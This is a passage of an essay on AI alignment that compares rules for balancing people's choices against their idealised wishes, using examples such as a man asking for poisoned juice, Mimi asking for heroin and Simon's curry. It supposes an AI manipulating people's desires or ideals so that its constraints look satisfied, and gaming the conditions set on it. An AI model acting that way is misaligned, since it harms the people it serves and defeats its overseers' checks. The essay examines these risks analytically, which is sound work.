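However, Nash's rule measures each side's gain against what it would get without a deal, and these sums assume that both would get nothing. Simon already spends all seven evenings in comfort, so a deal could only leave his everyday desires less satisfied, and none would be made. If the AI would otherwise impose the hermit's life, the same would be true of his ideal. The result therefore depends on which side prevails without a deal.

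Arbital describes a dangerous example of this in bargaining between people. Suppose that if talks fail, one person chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that anyone else would create heaven. For most people, the value of letting the talks fail is

(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

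which is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand the whole future in return for not doing harm. Mimi's craving is in a similar position, because it can make her miserable until it gets what it wants.

In the discussion of Armstrong's *CEV*, a reader proposed Constrained Universal Altruism, under which an AI acts only where a person's actual and idealised wishes agree. Her actual wishes are those she has observably had, interpreted the way she now wants them to be. Her idealised wishes are those the AI predicts she would have if she understood what it understands, reasoned as well as it does, and had values closer to the ones she wishes she had. The reader included actual wishes as a safeguard, because the AI might get the idealised ones wrong without anyone being able to tell.

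The man wants a drink whether or not he knows about the poison, so he gets lemonade. Mimi's case is more difficult because the proposal counts actual wishes only where they agree with each other, and she wants both the heroin and to be free of it. The AI would not bring her heroin, but it might not be able to treat her either, since it may act only on her shared wishes. The AI would also leave Simon to order his own curry.

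*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a similar problem with a rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed. The rule allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. Suppose treatment is worth 10 to a recovered Mimi but −1 to Mimi as she is tonight, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both. Treatment fails the test because −1 is less than 0, while doing nothing always passes.

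Constrained Universal Altruism also relies on idealised wishes more than it first appears to. When groups disagree, the AI follows the moral rules that idealised versions of those groups would choose together. People's actual wishes therefore have less influence in disputes, where people may most want them to count.

The last rule is that the AI should refuse requests that conflict with a person's idealised preferences, but should rarely impose something on them because those preferences favour it. It would withhold the poison from the man, and it could safely bring him lemonade as well, since one sentence would persuade him. It would refuse to give Mimi heroin and would offer her treatment without forcing it on her, and it would normally let Simon have his curry.

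| Rule | A man asks for poisonous juice | Mimi asks for heroin | Simon orders a curry | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice | He gets the poison | She gets the heroin | He gets the curry | The juice and Mimi |
| Follow the ideal | He gets lemonade | She gets treatment, even if she refuses it tonight | He gets bread and water for life | Simon |
| Bargain | He gets half a glass of poison, unless the AI warns him first | She gets a smaller dose | He gets curry on some nights, or whatever the stronger side wants | The juice, and probably Mimi |
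| Act only on agreement | He gets lemonade | She gets no heroin, and perhaps no treatment | The AI leaves him to it | Mimi |
| Let the ideal forbid but rarely command | He gets lemonade | She gets no heroin, and an offer of treatment | He gets the curry, unless prohibitions pile up | Mimi if she refuses treatment, and perhaps Simon |

The bargain over the juice is easy to repair, because no part of the man wants poison and the AI only has to tell him about it. A smaller dose for Mimi isn't absurd, since doctors sometimes treat heroin addiction with gradually falling doses of a substitute. But a doctor sets the dose for Mimi's benefit, while a bargain gives weight to her craving because it is strong. One reader of Armstrong's *CEV* calls heroin addiction a desire out of proportion to the good it does, and a bargain would give such a desire more weight than it deserves.

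### Why a warning needs less certainty than an instruction

Yudkowsky argued for treating prohibitions and instructions differently because the AI's predictions become less reliable the further it extrapolates. In his example, an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake very highly may be no reason to fill people's lives with it now, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

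If Ruth's life could go in a hundred ways, an AI that wrongly rules one out leaves her with ninety-nine, while an AI that wrongly steers her into one takes away all the others. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to need less agreement before avoiding a narrow range of futures than before aiming for one. Instructions to pursue a future would also lose force much faster than warnings against one as predictions became more distant or less certain.

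He gave no formula, but we can invent some numbers. Suppose the AI is 80% sure what an extrapolated Ruth would say. Each step away from the actual Ruth multiplies the force of a warning by 0.9 and the force of an instruction by 0.5, and the AI ignores anything below 0.5. Three steps away,

warning: 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58

instruction: 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.10

so the AI would heed the warning and ignore the instruction. If the actual Ruth would readily agree, both would have a force of 0.8 and the AI could act on either. That is why it can bring the man lemonade.

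Prohibitions are safer than instructions only if there are few of them. An AI could forbid Simon's curry, then his guests, then his heating and his music. Each prohibition removes only one thing, but together they leave him only the hermit's life. The AI would have to consider its prohibitions together, and treat a set that leaves only one way to live as an instruction to live that way.

Refusing a request can also be harmful in itself. Without heroin, Mimi will go through withdrawal, and if she turns down treatment, the AI may have made her night worse without bringing her closer to recovery.

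If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wanted a newly built AI to leave the problem alone, ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

Within two days, however, he decided that the rules about how much agreement the AI needs might suit a world that people would enjoy living in, but did not necessarily belong in the AI's starting procedure. If objections could easily block every change to that procedure, people might never get beyond the programmers' first attempt. The asymmetry makes it harder for an AI to act on its mistakes about people, but could also make the programmers' mistakes harder to correct.

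### When the person still disagrees

Yudkowsky was much stricter about what people may do to each other. He thought a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". People are bad at such extrapolation and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. We shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, such as parents and children.

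He thought an AI needed different precautions, as the story of the genie suggests. An AI might predict Fred's wishes much better than a friend could, and it wouldn't necessarily share the human tendency to meddle. But the people who built it would have that tendency, and Fred couldn't easily check its predictions. Fred can also leave a friend who is wrong about him, but he may not be able to get away from a very powerful AI.

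One reply is that the AI needn't make decisions about individual lives at all. Yudkowsky suggested that, in a world people would enjoy, it would set a few general background rules that anyone could learn. He compared them to facts of nature, such as people growing weaker with age and dying. Such an AI might make heroin less addictive for everyone without intervening in what a particular person eats for dinner. This is less intrusive than supervising each person, but someone who disliked the new rules might be unable to avoid them.

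Yudkowsky also guessed that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies and just ask it what they would want. He has a point, but if the AI doesn't explain why it is overruling people, they have little chance of finding its mistakes.

The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of purified preferences, defends choice by arguing that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they may turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. He also thinks economists should address their advice to people themselves rather than to an imaginary planner who looks after them. On this view, Joe, who regretted having the cake, could accept both the choice and the regret as his own.

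This is a good argument for letting Simon have his curry. It works less well for the man with the juice, who never wanted the opportunity to drink poison. Mimi might even pay to have fewer opportunities. If she asks the AI on Sunday to refuse her heroin on Tuesday, the refusal respects a choice she made, and the charge of paternalism is much weaker.

Unfortunately, Simon could use the same method to bind himself to the hermit's life. An AI could reasonably accept such requests for a limited time, then ask again. Mimi may well want to renew the arrangement after a month without heroin. Simon, after a month of bread and water, could say from recent experience whether he still wants to live by his ideal.

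### Why idealised wishes should count at all

Overriding Simon is harder to justify if his idealised wishes have no special authority. Many philosophers believe that things are good for a person because she wants them. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why, if that is so, we should consult a better-informed version of her instead of the actual one.

Sobel describes Enoch's comparison between improving a person before consulting her and charging a watch's battery. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and we would have no such reason to charge the battery. Enoch thinks improving the person makes sense in the same way, if there is something independent for her to get right. But then her wants don't make things good for her.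 Relying on her actual wants avoids this problem, but it gives clearly wrong answers, such as that poisonous juice is good for the man who asks for it.

Enoch considers several replies to his argument. One is that idealised wants give more plausible answers. He responds that many theories could be built to give plausible answers, so a theory based on idealised wants needs some further reason in its favour. Another reply is that people already trust their wants more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks this is because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that information helps them see what is really valuable. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat philosophers who openly set out to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

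Sobel instead defends idealisation because it shows a person what her options would really be like. To find out which ice cream she likes best, she might clean her palate before each taste so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. This makes sure that she is responding to the ice cream, without having to assume that one flavour is best whatever she thinks of it. Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again objects to philosophers who base value on our responses but count only some of them.

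Sobel's reason supports some improvements much better than others. It is a good reason to tell the man about the poison and to make sure Simon knows what living as a hermit is like. It doesn't clearly justify giving Ruth more willpower or fifty more years of growing up with other people, since she could understand her options without either. Mimi already knows what heroin is like, so the best reason to side against her craving is that she does so herself.

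Yudkowsky doesn't need to answer Enoch in full, because he claims no moral authority for CEV. If CEV did something he disagreed with, he would feel no obligation to change his mind. He only needs practical reasons to think it would serve people better than the alternatives. Arbital's version is more exposed to Enoch's objection, because it equates what is right with what an idealised person would want.

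Even if Enoch is right that value doesn't depend on what we want, what Ruth would want if she were better informed could still be useful evidence of what is good for her, just as a working watch is useful evidence of the time. Much weaker evidence of this kind could justify warning her than would justify making her decisions for her.

### An AI that changes what people want

All five rules become less reliable if the AI influences the wants it consults. Kanwal and Tran argue that it inevitably will, because people form their preferences partly through using technology. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. Changing what someone wants in life would be a much larger effect, but a personal assistant could have years to influence Ruth.

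Suppose a woman thinks she ought to visit her father but wants to stay in. An AI could make her ideal and her desire agree by changing either one. It could make her father's house so appealing that she no longer wanted to stay in, or it could send her so many articles about the importance of rest that she stopped thinking she ought to visit him. In both cases, a researcher who compared what she wanted with what she thought she should want would find that the two now matched.

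Each rule can give the AI a reason to change people's desires or ideals. An AI that follows people's choices may teach them to want things that are easy to supply, and one that follows their ideals may encourage ideals that are easy to satisfy. If the AI can act only where the two agree, it gains more freedom by creating agreement. Constrained Universal Altruism therefore forbids the AI to alter people's minds unless their shared wishes include it.

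Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how much an AI may change people. At regular intervals, researchers would estimate the gap between what a person wants and what she would have wanted without the AI, or with some other suitable comparison. They would cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of all the gaps. Suppose Ruth's wish to see her father would have stayed at 8 out of 10, but with an AI assistant it falls to 7, then 6, then 5 over three months. The gaps are

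8 − 7 = 1, 8 − 6 = 2, 8 − 5 = 3

and their sum is 6. If the caps were 2.5 at any one time and 10 in total, the assistant would break the first cap in the third month.

The method has some awkward results. If the assistant helped Ruth to enjoy singing 1 point more and the gap stayed constant, the method would count that point again every month, and the total would exceed its cap in the eleventh. If researchers compare Mimi with how she would be without help, curing her addiction also counts as a large influence and may exceed the caps. Kanwal and Tran accept that this comparison is inadequate for harms like addiction, where an AI may have to step in to protect a person's ability to run her own life.

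They propose further conditions. The AI should not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values, and at the end she should approve of how things went. It should not make her factual mistakes worse, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

An AI could easily cheat some of these conditions if they were the only ones it had to meet. For example, it could stop Ruth from feeling torn by persuading her not to care about her father. The caps on influence are partly meant to prevent this. But Kanwal and Tran's proposal is theoretical, and researchers would still have to estimate what Ruth would have wanted without the AI. They could begin by giving an assistant to some people and not others, then comparing how the two groups' wants change.

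### Mistakes that are hard to undo

A meddling friend might spoil a few of Ruth's evenings, but a powerful AI could make the same mistake with everyone at once and could raise the next generation to see nothing wrong with it.

Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines that many Americans from 1800 would be horrified to see the year 2000, and that even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people. He is sure that something about any good future would shock people today in the same way.

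If those Americans had built an AI to enforce their ideals, it might have forbidden such marriages ever since. A rule that ideals may forbid actions but rarely require them would not have helped, because this ideal was a prohibition. To avoid this, the AI would have had to extrapolate their views far enough to predict that they or their descendants would change their minds.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. The judge would have difficulty telling whether a shocking outcome was a disaster or an improvement that people don't yet appreciate. Yudkowsky also refused to write a list of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. Arbital advises against attempting coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with the first advanced AI, and recommends starting with an AI that carries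 out limited tasks.

Yudkowsky's main protection against lasting mistakes is the AI's ability to rewrite its own procedure if people would want it to. He writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This protection depends on the AI correctly predicting who would object, and not having taught those people not to object.
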